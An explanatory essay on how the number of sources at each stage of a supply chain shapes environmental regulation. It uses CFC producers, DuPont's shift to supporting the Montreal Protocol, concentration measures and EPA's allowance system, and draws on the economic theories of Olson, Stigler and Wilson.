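# Few CFC Producers, Many Greenhouse Gas Emitters: How the Concentration of Sources Shapes Regulation

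## Counting sources, and who gains and who pays

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and are barely toxic, and from the 1930s onward manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and later to clean electronic parts. They are also extremely stable. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that this stability lets CFC molecules last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom that breaks up an ozone molecule is left free to break up another, so a single atom can destroy thousands. Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer. In 1985 researchers of the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone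 above Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, which became known as the "ozone hole".

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It limits each country's production and consumption of listed chemicals, and the parties have tightened those limits several times. The amended schedule required richer countries to end CFC production, with a few exempted uses, by 1996. Developing countries, known as Article 5 parties, had until 2010, and richer countries pay for much of their compliance through a Multilateral Fund. Every UN member state has ratified the treaty. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

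Greenhouse gases let sunlight through but absorb the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so the planet warms as they build up. The most important is carbon dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. Methane and nitrous oxide come largely from farming, and methane also comes from landfills and leaking wells. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed to stabilize the levels of these gases but did not specify how much each country must cut. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrialized countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The level of carbon dioxide in the air has kept rising under all three agreements.

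A common explanation for the difference is the number of sources. About twenty chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, few enough to meet in one room, while greenhouse gases come from power plants, farms, vehicles and homes everywhere. This explanation is partly right, but the comparison usually counts the producers of CFCs against the users of fossil fuels.

### Makers, users, machines and states

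CFCs had many users. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner describes a small group of large producers selling to customers who ranged from refrigeration repair shops to big electronics manufacturers and were too varied to act together. The joint programs that producers set up in 1987 and 1988 to test substitute chemicals began with thirteen members and later had seventeen. Each machine that contained CFCs was also a possible source of leaks. Carbon emissions from oil similarly involve few producers and many users. A motorist's exhaust began as crude oil from a well and passed through a refinery, and the world has far fewer oil producers and refiners than motorists.

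The number of sources therefore depends on which stage of the chain is counted. Source concentration here means how few actors account for most of a harmful output at a stated stage. The point of control is the stage at which a rule applies, either upstream (manufacture or extraction) or downstream (use and release). A regulator can sometimes choose the point of control, and so choose how many actors to deal with.

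The negotiators in Montreal chose to count CFCs upstream, where they are made and traded. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, which an official can work out from factory and customs records without inspecting any equipment. This figure leaves out gas made in earlier years and still held in equipment, foam or storage, which specialists call the bank. A country can therefore report zero consumption while its old refrigerators go on leaking. States are another thing to count, because a treaty binds governments, which must then bind the firms on their territory.

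Economists have two standard measures of concentration. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few firms, usually four. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the score itself.

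Suppose five firms make a hypothetical gas, with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The first and third firms have their plants in one country, the second in another, and the last two in a third country. Ten thousand workshops of equal size put the gas into 50 million identical machines.

| Stage | Actors | Top-four share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 5 | 95% | 2,850 | 3.5 |
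| Producing states | 3 | 100% | 4,150 | 2.4 |
| Workshops | 10,000 | 0.04% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Machines | 50 million | 0.000008% | 0.0002 | 50 million |

A careless writer could call the sources of this one gas either highly concentrated or very diffuse. The two measures, top-four share and HHI, can also disagree. If the five makers had shares of 24, 24, 24, 23 and 5 percent, the top-four share would still be 95 percent, but the HHI would drop to 2,282 because no single firm dominates.

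Both measures describe only the firms operating today. They do not show how easily a sixth firm could build a plant once a rule had raised the price, which matters a good deal for regulation.

### Why small groups organize

Counting sources does not show who will fight over a rule. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the belief, then common across the social sciences, that people with a shared interest will band together to pursue it. He argued that this does not follow from self-interest. Suppose a rule hurts all ten thousand workshops. Every owner would benefit from its repeal, even those who paid nothing toward the campaign, so a calculating owner lets the others pay. Even when all the members of a large group agree on the goal, Olson argued, they will act only if they are coerced or get a separate reward for contributing.

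Small groups are different, as the example of the invented gas shows. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $5 million and would save the five makers a total of $20 million, divided in proportion to output. The largest firm would save $8 million, so it could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $3 million ahead. The smallest firm would gain $1 million without contributing, an instance of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If the same $20 million were at stake for the workshops, each would gain only $2,000, and none would spend $5 million to get it.

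Olson added that even small groups usually do less than would be best for them as a group. The largest maker keeps 40 cents of every dollar the industry gains, so it stops spending once an extra dollar of lobbying brings the industry less than $2.50, although the five together would profit from more lobbying until the return fell to $1. Whether anyone lobbies therefore depends on the largest single stake. An industry with one firm at 40 percent and six thousand tiny ones has an HHI of about 1,600, much lower than that of the five makers, but its largest firm would still be willing to pay for a lobbyist.

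Olson's logic applies to treaties among states as much as to trade associations lobbying against rules, and it gives small groups an advantage in both. All countries share the benefit of reduced pollution, whether or not they helped reduce it. A country that produces a large share of a pollutant, or would suffer a large share of the damage, has more reason to cut than a country with a small share of either.

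Olson had forerunners, including E. E. Schattschneider. Giberson (2010) points to Schattschneider's 1935 book on American tariff-making, which found that the interests for and against a tariff were in theory about equal, but Congress heard almost entirely from supporters.

### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators. The state has the power to coerce, which no firm has, and Stigler asked which firms would want to use that power and who would let them. He argued that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for" the benefit of the industry it covers. He considered burdensome rules exceptions that the same theory could explain.

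Stigler listed four things an industry may want from government: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive because new firms enter the industry to share it. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that a $2.5 billion subsidy would have satisfied the refiners equally well, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. As an example of barriers against new competitors, Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

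Stigler was more careful about the link between concentration and political strength than later citations suggest. He conceded that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behavior and could offer only "plausible conjectures", one being that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. His evidence was thin. He compared the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began licensing occupations, gave results that he called "not robust".

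The article qualifies its argument in two ways. First, small firms tend to gain more from regulation than their market share would predict, because they have votes and sympathy. The smallest oil refiners, for example, got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Second, whatever helps an industry organize also helps its opponents. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, won licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. A chemical maker may face the same kind of opposition if it sells to a few large manufacturers, but probably not if it sells to ten thousand workshops.

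Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that within a few years of Stigler's article the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, although the theory predicted that incumbents would keep their barriers. At about the same time, it passed many environmental laws that industry had fought. Stigler's truck evidence can also be explained without industry influence. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls, but heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about public safety might have set the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interest without showing one. For CFCs, this last objection matters most, because a rule could conceivably have both enriched the makers and saved the ozone layer.

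The economist Sam Peltzman repaired part of the theory in 1976. In Peltzman's version, as Carrigan and Coglianese summarize it, a regulator looks for the mix of support from all interested groups that is politically worth most, and so gives no single group everything. In symbols, the regulator sets a price *p* to maximize political support *M*(*p*, π), which falls as the price rises and grows with industry profit π. At the best price for the regulator,

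−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

so the support lost among consumers from a slightly higher price just equals the support gained from the industry. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak and dπ/dp is zero. A small price cut there costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers, so the regulator stops somewhere below it. Concentrated producers still do well, but Peltzman leaves room for them to lose ground when the public starts to pay attention, as it did after 1985.

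### Four kinds of politics

The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the capture argument was too simple. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it, and the resulting 1980 book sorts policies by who gains and who pays. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) sets out the four combinations. The examples below come from a university teaching table, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

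| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics (rivers and harbors projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

In client politics, the case Stigler described, a few people gain, everyone else loses a little, and nobody objects. In interest group politics, two organized groups oppose each other. Majoritarian politics has no such contest between organized groups, so much depends on whether the public thinks the policy is worthwhile. Entrepreneurial politics is hard for any theory of capture to explain, because a small group loses heavily to benefit a public that barely notices. Such a policy needs someone, perhaps a legislator or a campaigning scientist, to make the public care long enough for a law to pass.

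A CFC ban seems at first to belong in that cell, because its costs fall on a few chemical makers while it protects everyone's skin. A carbon tax fits less well. It would impose large costs on coal and oil companies, but it would also raise the cost of heating and driving for nearly everyone, and most of its benefits would go to people not yet born. Both the companies and the wider public could therefore oppose it.

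The same problem can fall into more than one cell, however, because Wilson classifies *changes* in policy by how each one affects the spread of costs and benefits, as Gustavsson (1980) notes in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. A ban on CFC spray cans, a tax on CFCs and a quota for CFC makers all address one problem, but they can lead to three different kinds of politics. DeLong also cites a difficulty that the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised in an earlier review, which is that often nobody knows beforehand how the costs and benefits will fall. CFC makers faced this difficulty in 1974, when they could not tell whether a profitable substitute existed.

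Wilson gave ideas more weight than Stigler did, and held that what officials had learned in college could shape an agency's choices decades later. A reply to Stigler in the anniversary series of ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that regulations come about in several ways, but that in nearly every case it matters a great deal whether the regulators themselves expect a rule to do good. If that is right, the explanation has to include what officials came to believe about stratospheric chemistry as well as the number of firms.

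### Rules that pay the regulated

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994), the political scientists Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell combined Stigler's and Olson's ideas to explain environmental rules, including the Montreal Protocol. They argue that such rules work best when the regulated firms gain something tangible from them. In what they call a Stiglerian situation, the regulated firms benefit, the costs are spread across many people, and the rule is stable because those best placed to undermine it want to keep it. In an Olsonian situation, a few bear the costs and many benefit, so the few organize and the rule is always under attack. Compensating those few can make an Olsonian situation more like a Stiglerian one.

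Wilson's table includes both, as client politics and entrepreneurial politics. Oye and Maxwell (1993), in *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, add that the public may be better off in the Stiglerian case, because a limit on output can work as a cartel. Suppose the five makers of the invented gas sell 100 million kilograms a year at $1.50, and each kilogram costs $1.40 to make. Together they earn $10 million in profit. A treaty then caps output at 70 million kilograms and divides the quota among them. If the price rises to $2, they earn $42 million, and less gas reaches the atmosphere. Customers pay $35 million more for what they still buy, and companies that had hoped to enter the business cannot.

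Something like this seems to have happened with CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favor of international limits in 1986, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that those limits offered it more profitable markets in substitutes. The invented example, though, works only if customers keep buying at the higher price and outsiders stay out of the market. Coal producers would find it harder to profit in a similar way because other companies sell most of what replaces coal, and on an Olsonian reading one would expect fossil fuel companies to oppose limits.

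### Easier to watch, harder to overrule

A small number of sources should be easier to inspect, negotiate with and punish, but by Olson's logic they should also be better at blocking regulation in the first place. Describing few sources simply as an advantage leaves out their ability to block it, so the expected effects of concentration on monitoring, bargaining and enforcement are worth stating separately.

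The advantage of having few sources seems most secure in monitoring. A regulator can add up the output of five plants from five reports and send someone to check each one. Scientists can then compare that bottom-up total with a top-down estimate, which infers emissions from measurements of the air. If the top-down estimate is higher than the reports can explain, there are only a few places to look. Cheating at a concentrated stage should therefore come to light quickly, and investigators should be able to trace it to a site. Evidence against this prediction would include a large maker that hid substantial output for many years, or good, cheap monitoring of a source with millions of owners, unless the regulator had managed it by counting further upstream. Relying on few reporters also carries a risk. If the largest of the five makers conceals a tenth of its output, a single false report leaves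 out 4 percent of the world total.

Theories of bargaining suggest that concentration could either speed up or slow down agreement. Five firms make ten possible pairs, twenty firms make 190 and ten thousand workshops make nearly 50 million, so talks among a few ought to be quicker. But a firm with 40 percent of output can wreck a deal by staying out, and it can afford a long campaign against it. Concentration should therefore speed up agreement when the leading producers expect to gain or be compensated, and slow it when they expect to lose.

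That prediction can become impossible to refute. If firms support a rule, one can always say afterwards that they must have expected to profit from it, and if they oppose it, that they must have expected a loss. A fair test needs evidence of their expected profits that is independent of the position they took, and preferably older, such as research budgets, patents and internal forecasts. It would then count against the prediction if governments quickly adopted a rule that a few large producers resisted to the end and that cost them money. It would count against it just as much if thousands of small sources promptly reached a binding agreement with no upstream firm to sign on their behalf.

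Enforcement should be easier when there are few sources, because inspectors can visit each one more often. An agency that can afford a hundred inspections a year can visit each of five plants twenty times, but each of ten thousand workshops has only a 1 percent chance of a visit. If a workshop saves $1,000 by cheating, the fine has to exceed $100,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average, and few courts would impose that on a repair shop. Violations should therefore be rare and short among the few producers and common further down the chain, for example in smuggling or in venting gas during repairs. However, a government may hesitate to close one of only five plants when hospitals and food stores depend on its product. A long, open violation by a major producer that went unpunished would be evidence against this prediction.

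Small users whom nobody inspects may still comply widely if a substitute costs no more than the old chemical, so their compliance would not necessarily be a counterexample either. Producers would also have little reason to lobby or cheat. CFCs and fossil fuels differ in the cost of their substitutes as well as in the number of their sources, so comparing those two cases alone cannot separate the effects.

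## The CFC manufacturers, 1974 to 1996

### Nineteen companies and some guesswork

The usual count of about twenty CFC makers matches the industry's own survey. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, collected yearly production figures for the two most common compounds, CFC-11, used mainly in foam and spray cans, and CFC-12, used mainly in refrigeration and spray cans. Its *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 reporting companies based in nine countries. One of them, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977. DuPont appears twice because its Canadian company filed separately.

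The 19 active companies made most of the world's supply, though their share was larger for one gas than for the other:

| Output in 1981, million pounds | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 632.6 | 774.5 |
| Indian companies (estimate) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe (estimate) | 50.6 | 213.5 |
| Estimated world total | 683.7 | 990.4 |
| Reporting companies' share | 93% | 78% |

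The shares are 632.6 ÷ 683.7 and 774.5 ÷ 990.4. For the two gases together the figure is 84 percent.

Only the first row is based on current company returns. Two Soviet scientists had published their country's output for 1968 to 1975, when it grew by 18 percent a year, and the compilers assumed the same growth before and after. This made their 1981 estimate 2.7 times the 1975 figure. The compilers put Eastern Europe at 15 percent of the Soviet level and entered China as zero, although Chinese production later became important. If Soviet and Eastern European output had stayed at its 1975 level, the reporting companies would have made 97 percent of the CFC-11 and 90 percent of the CFC-12.

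The estimates also changed considerably from one edition to the next. For the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981), the accountants averaged the reporting companies' guesses about these countries, which gave cumulative totals through 1980 of 484 million pounds of CFC-11 and 789 million of CFC-12. The next edition's method implies 253 million and 1,164 million for the same years. "Most of the world's CFCs" is a safe description for both gases, but the 78 percent figure is uncertain.

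The survey published totals but not company shares, so it cannot be used to calculate a concentration ratio or an HHI. Federal regulations provide company figures for the United States. The government later gave each company a quota based on its 1986 activity, and the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rulebook, still lists the amounts for producers in *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*. A companion list, *Apportionment of baseline consumption allowances for class I controlled substances*, adds importers and subtracts exports. The table also includes CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts.

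| 1986 baseline | Companies | Top-four share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, producers only | 4 | 100% | 2,760 | 3.6 |
| CFC-11, producers and importers | 10 | 97% | 2,580 | 3.9 |
| CFC-12, producers only | 4 | 100% | 3,090 | 3.2 |
| CFC-12, producers and importers | 9 | 97% | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| CFC-113, producers only | 2 | 100% | 6,050 | 1.7 |
| CFC-113, producers and importers | 7 | 99% | 5,540 | 1.8 |

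Among CFC-11 producers, DuPont had a 36.9 percent share, Allied-Signal 25.2 percent, Elf Atochem 23.8 percent and LaRoche 14.0 percent. The squares of these shares add up to about 2,760. Including importers more than doubles the number of companies on the CFC-11 list, but they supplied only about 3 percent of the gas.

Across the five CFCs that the 1987 treaty covered, DuPont held 50 percent of the American production baseline by weight, and the HHI was about 3,490. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s.

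These lists reflect plant ownership in 1995, which makes 1986 look slightly more concentrated than it was. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report from a US government laboratory, lists seven American makers of CFCs and halons, the related bromine compounds in fire extinguishers. The later lists omit three of these companies (Racon, Pennwalt and Kaiser) and add one CFC maker, LaRoche. The French company Atochem had bought Racon, and Atochem's parent, Elf Aquitaine, had made an offer for Pennwalt. If Elf Atochem's CFC-11 share had originally been split equally between two firms, the 1986 HHI would have been about 2,480.

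### Why the treaty counts production

The industry had its own monitoring system years before any treaty required one. Each company sent its figures to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, which added them up and published the totals, so competitors did not see each other's output. The accountants stated that they had not tried to verify the figures independently. DuPont, which was the largest producer and supplied some of the data itself, then calculated world production and releases from these totals, as the Chemical Manufacturers Association explained in the 1980 edition.

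Each company also estimated its own probable error, and the accountants combined the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For all the CFC-11 that the reporting companies had made since 1931, the combined error was plus or minus 1.2 percent. The formula assumes that the companies' mistakes were unrelated and would partly cancel out. The figure therefore did not account for any underreporting common to all the companies, or for the much larger uncertainty about Soviet output.

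McDonald puts CFC losses during production at under 2 percent and says that most emissions came from use, testing and disposal. According to McDonald, negotiators regulated production and trade instead because the users were widely dispersed and extremely hard to monitor. Under these controls, CFCs already produced but not yet released could continue to leak.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon benefited from this choice. In December 1987 it needed 1986 figures for every American producer, importer and exporter, because the treaty measured all cuts against that year. EPA's notice in the Federal Register (1987) put the number of producers at seven and of importers and exporters at fewer than 20. Companies that only used CFCs in manufacturing did not have to report. The others had 30 days to reply and faced fines of up to $25,000 a day if they did not. EPA skipped the usual round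 of public comment, partly because the rule would burden so few firms.

EPA could not rely on the trade association's figures alone because they were totals and left out most of the chemicals in the treaty. It also did not rely only on letters to the companies it knew about, because they might have missed a company. This suggests that even a short list of importers was hard to complete.

Companies that failed to report also risked losing their claim to a future quota. This gave them a strong reason to reply, but it may also have encouraged them to exaggerate, because a higher figure for 1986 would mean a larger quota. EPA asked for customs entry numbers, ports and dates for imports, and for supporting documents such as production logs. Checking these records was practical for two dozen firms but would have been impractical for every garage that recharged car air conditioners.

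### Ten years of resistance

When Rowland and Molina published their hypothesis in 1974, spray cans accounted for more than half of American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont warned that industries linked to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

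The producers lost the argument over spray cans with their own customers before they lost it with regulators. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal ban. Other propellants worked well enough, and companies that sold to households had more to fear from worried shoppers than from changing propellants. Federal agencies prohibited nearly all aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978.

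The reporting companies' worldwide sales of CFCs for spray cans fell from 953 million pounds in 1976 to 489 million in 1981. American producers were left with idle plants and little power to raise prices, which stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. European governments had rejected the American approach, so Atochem and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) kept selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont had learned that regulation could hurt its business when foreign rivals did not face the same rules.

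In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend regulation to other uses and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, through which producers and users lobbied together. This fits Olson's theory, since a few large producers had enough at stake to help organize thousands of scattered users.

EPA's proposal stalled, though it is unclear how much the Alliance contributed to that. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from American spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry no longer needed a lobby by then. The industry's earlier warnings about cost and uncertainty may have mattered more,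 particularly in Europe.

The small number of producers did not lead to early control of CFCs. According to Falkner, the producers fought regulation for more than ten years. Before 1987 there was no binding international limit on CFC production, and only a handful of countries had joined the American aerosol ban in whole or in part. According to figures in McDonald, the reporting companies made 813,000 metric tons of the two main gases in 1974, fewer than 600,000 in 1982, and 806,000 in 1987. By then, growth in other uses and other countries had almost offset the effect of the ban.

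### DuPont changes sides

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a company review of the evidence. The industry's production survey showed that refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and DuPont expected growth of several percent a year to continue. When Steed and McFarland put that growth into atmospheric models, nearly every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

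DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position, then endorsed international limits in September 1986. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to force them out of the market. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a global limit, but only if it left room for some growth.

European and American producers also stood to lose different things. In 1987 companies in the European Community made 376,000 metric tons of CFC-11 and CFC-12, compared with 242,000 in the United States, and exported almost 30 percent of their output. Spray cans accounted for half of European use. As McDonald points out, Europe could meet a 50 percent cut mostly by giving up CFC spray cans, for which known alternatives existed. American companies had already made that change, so they would have to start cutting CFCs in refrigeration and foam. DuPont supported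 the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would not gain a competitive advantage.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 froze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989. It required cuts to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred to take 20 or 30 years. According to Falkner, Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks and then accepted it more or less grudgingly.

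Producers had resisted regulation for twelve years, but governments signed a treaty within a year of DuPont's announcement. The number of producers had hardly changed over those years, so it cannot explain the reversal, but it may explain why the treaty followed so quickly. Once DuPont, which accounted for half of American output, had changed its position, only a few other sizable producers remained, and their governments knew who they were.

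### From a 50 percent cut to a phase-out

On March 15, 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Steed and McFarland recommended that DuPont stop making CFCs almost entirely, and within a week its senior managers accepted the advice. DuPont's head of external affairs argued that rivals would soon announce the same decision, and that the company should go first and take the credit.

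Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. In April 1989 it set itself a deadline of 1995, five years earlier than DuPont's. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its sales, and Falkner writes that its managers did not want more bad publicity for so small a business. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community for a 1995 deadline, although Britain, France and Spain preferred 2000.

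By this stage the large producers disagreed mainly over what would replace CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but damage ozone much less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine but are greenhouse gases. DuPont and Atochem expanded HCFC production while they developed HFCs. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and tried to persuade its customers and the British government that an early switch was possible. Atochem's purchase of Racon was consistent with its expansion of HCFC production, since Racon was the smallest CFC producer in the United States but an important source of HCFC-22.

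Governments tended to take the positions of their own producers. In the early 1990s the United States and France wanted to keep HCFCs in use for a long time, while most other European countries wanted to end them sooner. At the 1990 London meeting, the European Community proposed ending CFC use by 1997. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. The parties settled on 2000, which Falkner describes as the lowest common denominator.

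Two years later, in 1992, the parties moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996 with little controversy. Scientists had found further ozone losses, and user industries had replaced CFCs faster than anyone had expected. In the United States, the industry had organized a decade earlier to stop EPA from regulating at all. This time, industry groups and environmental organizations both petitioned for a faster phase-out, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993).

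### Profit, science or fear of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize the profit motive. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Much of the increase would cover higher costs, but the new processes also required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which would keep smaller competitors out. Buyers could bear the higher price because the chemical made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner, but they would not pay it voluntarily while cheap CFCs were on sale.

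DuPont's research spending helps test this account because the company made most of its spending decisions before it took a public position. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, when more regulation seemed likely, and withdrew the funding in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely. It revived the program in 1986, before the treaty existed, and committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. The company evidently believed that substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs.

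The prospect of profit helps to explain why DuPont could accept a limit in 1986, but not why the company changed its mind that year. If profit had been enough, DuPont could have supported EPA's plan in 1980, but it organized the opposition instead. Its margins were already poor by then, and its chemists had identified several possible replacements, although all of them were too toxic or too expensive at the time.

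The new market also disappointed DuPont in some respects. Its baseline covered 73 percent of American CFC-113 production, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Rather than wait for the chemical companies to supply a replacement, electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 metric tons in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Falkner concludes that the producers never found a solution in which everyone won, and that the treaty was a second-best outcome for them. This is a fair objection to the idea that they designed the treaty to enrich themselves, but it is weaker evidence of what DuPont expected in 1986, when the electronics industry still called CFCs essential.

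DuPont's executives gave science as their reason. One testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision, and the chairman said the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence. The timing supports their account, as does the promise DuPont made in the 1970s. But the 1986 decision did more to make a treaty possible, and scientists were still debating at the time whether CFCs or natural causes had produced the ozone hole. Even after the 1988 report, DuPont could have insisted, as most user industries did, that the existing treaty was a reasonable precaution.

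Fear of domestic regulation fits the timing of the 1986 decision best. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted. Rules for the United States alone would have left ICI and Atochem free to carry on, as the aerosol ban had, whereas a treaty would bind them too. This also explains why DuPont cared so much about the treaty's terms for European producers.

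These motives are hard to separate, because the ozone hole made regulation more likely, and regulation created the market for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe consider politics, science and economic incentives all necessary. They relied on help from DuPont officials, who had an interest in how the decision was portrayed. Those officials denied, for instance, some outsiders' suggestion that expiring patents had influenced it.

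Producers such as DuPont and Hoechst were also flexible because they did not depend on CFCs, a factor that measures of market concentration do not capture. DuPont dominated the market, yet CFCs accounted for only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987. A company that made nothing else would probably have fought regulation much harder.

### Allowances for a handful of firms

EPA turned the treaty's national limits into company quotas, which it called allowances. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) explains that under the original rule of 1988, a company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for every kilogram it made, because production counts toward both of the treaty's limits. An importer needed only a consumption allowance. A company could get consumption allowances back by proving that it had exported CFCs.

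EPA gives the example of a producer with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 kilograms of consumption allowances. The producer can make 15 kilograms, which uses up its consumption allowances and leaves 5 kilograms of production allowances. If it then exports 5 kilograms to another country in the treaty, EPA grants it 5 kilograms of new consumption allowances, and it can make another 5 kilograms. The export lets the producer make 20 kilograms in total, but the amount left for American buyers is still 15.

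The 1988 rule weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-113 had a weight of 0.8, so an allowance for 80 kilograms of CFC-12 would cover 100 kilograms of CFC-113. Producers could therefore shift from one gas to another as demand changed. Allowances expired at the end of each period, so companies could not save them. Producers and importers had to report their output and imports every quarter.

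Companies could also trade allowances. From 1992 EPA deducted an extra 1 percent from the seller, so a company that sold 100,000 kilograms lost 101,000, and each sale slightly reduced the total allowances. With four main CFC producers and a short list of importers, EPA could track these accounts without inspecting every workshop. Paperwork was a weaker control where it depended on events abroad. For example, producers could exceed their ordinary quotas to supply developing countries if they gave adequate assurances that nobody would re-export the gas.

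The system protected the existing companies as well as the ozone layer. EPA based allowances on activity in 1986, so a new American producer would have had to buy them. The treaty extended some of this protection abroad by banning CFC imports from countries that neither joined nor complied. The treaty could not prevent new plants everywhere, and McDonald mentions that Formosa Plastics, a Taiwanese company, planned to start production in 1989. But inside the United States, the rules removed the threat of a new competitor like the sixth firm in the earlier example.

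They also created a possible windfall. As supply shrank, prices could rise, and companies that had received free allowances would keep the extra revenue. This is close to the cartel that Oye and Maxwell describe. The concentrated industry had helped to shape the rules, but Congress, at the urging of environmental groups, taxed CFCs and captured part of that revenue. Congress also restricted HCFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production.

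As the phase-out approached, EPA could cut every company's quota by lowering one percentage. The rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Grant and phase reduction of baseline production and consumption allowances* gave each company 25 percent of its baseline for CFCs in 1994 and 1995, and nothing in 1996. DuPont's quota for the five main CFCs fell from 166 million kilograms to about 41 million, and then to zero, apart from exempted uses.

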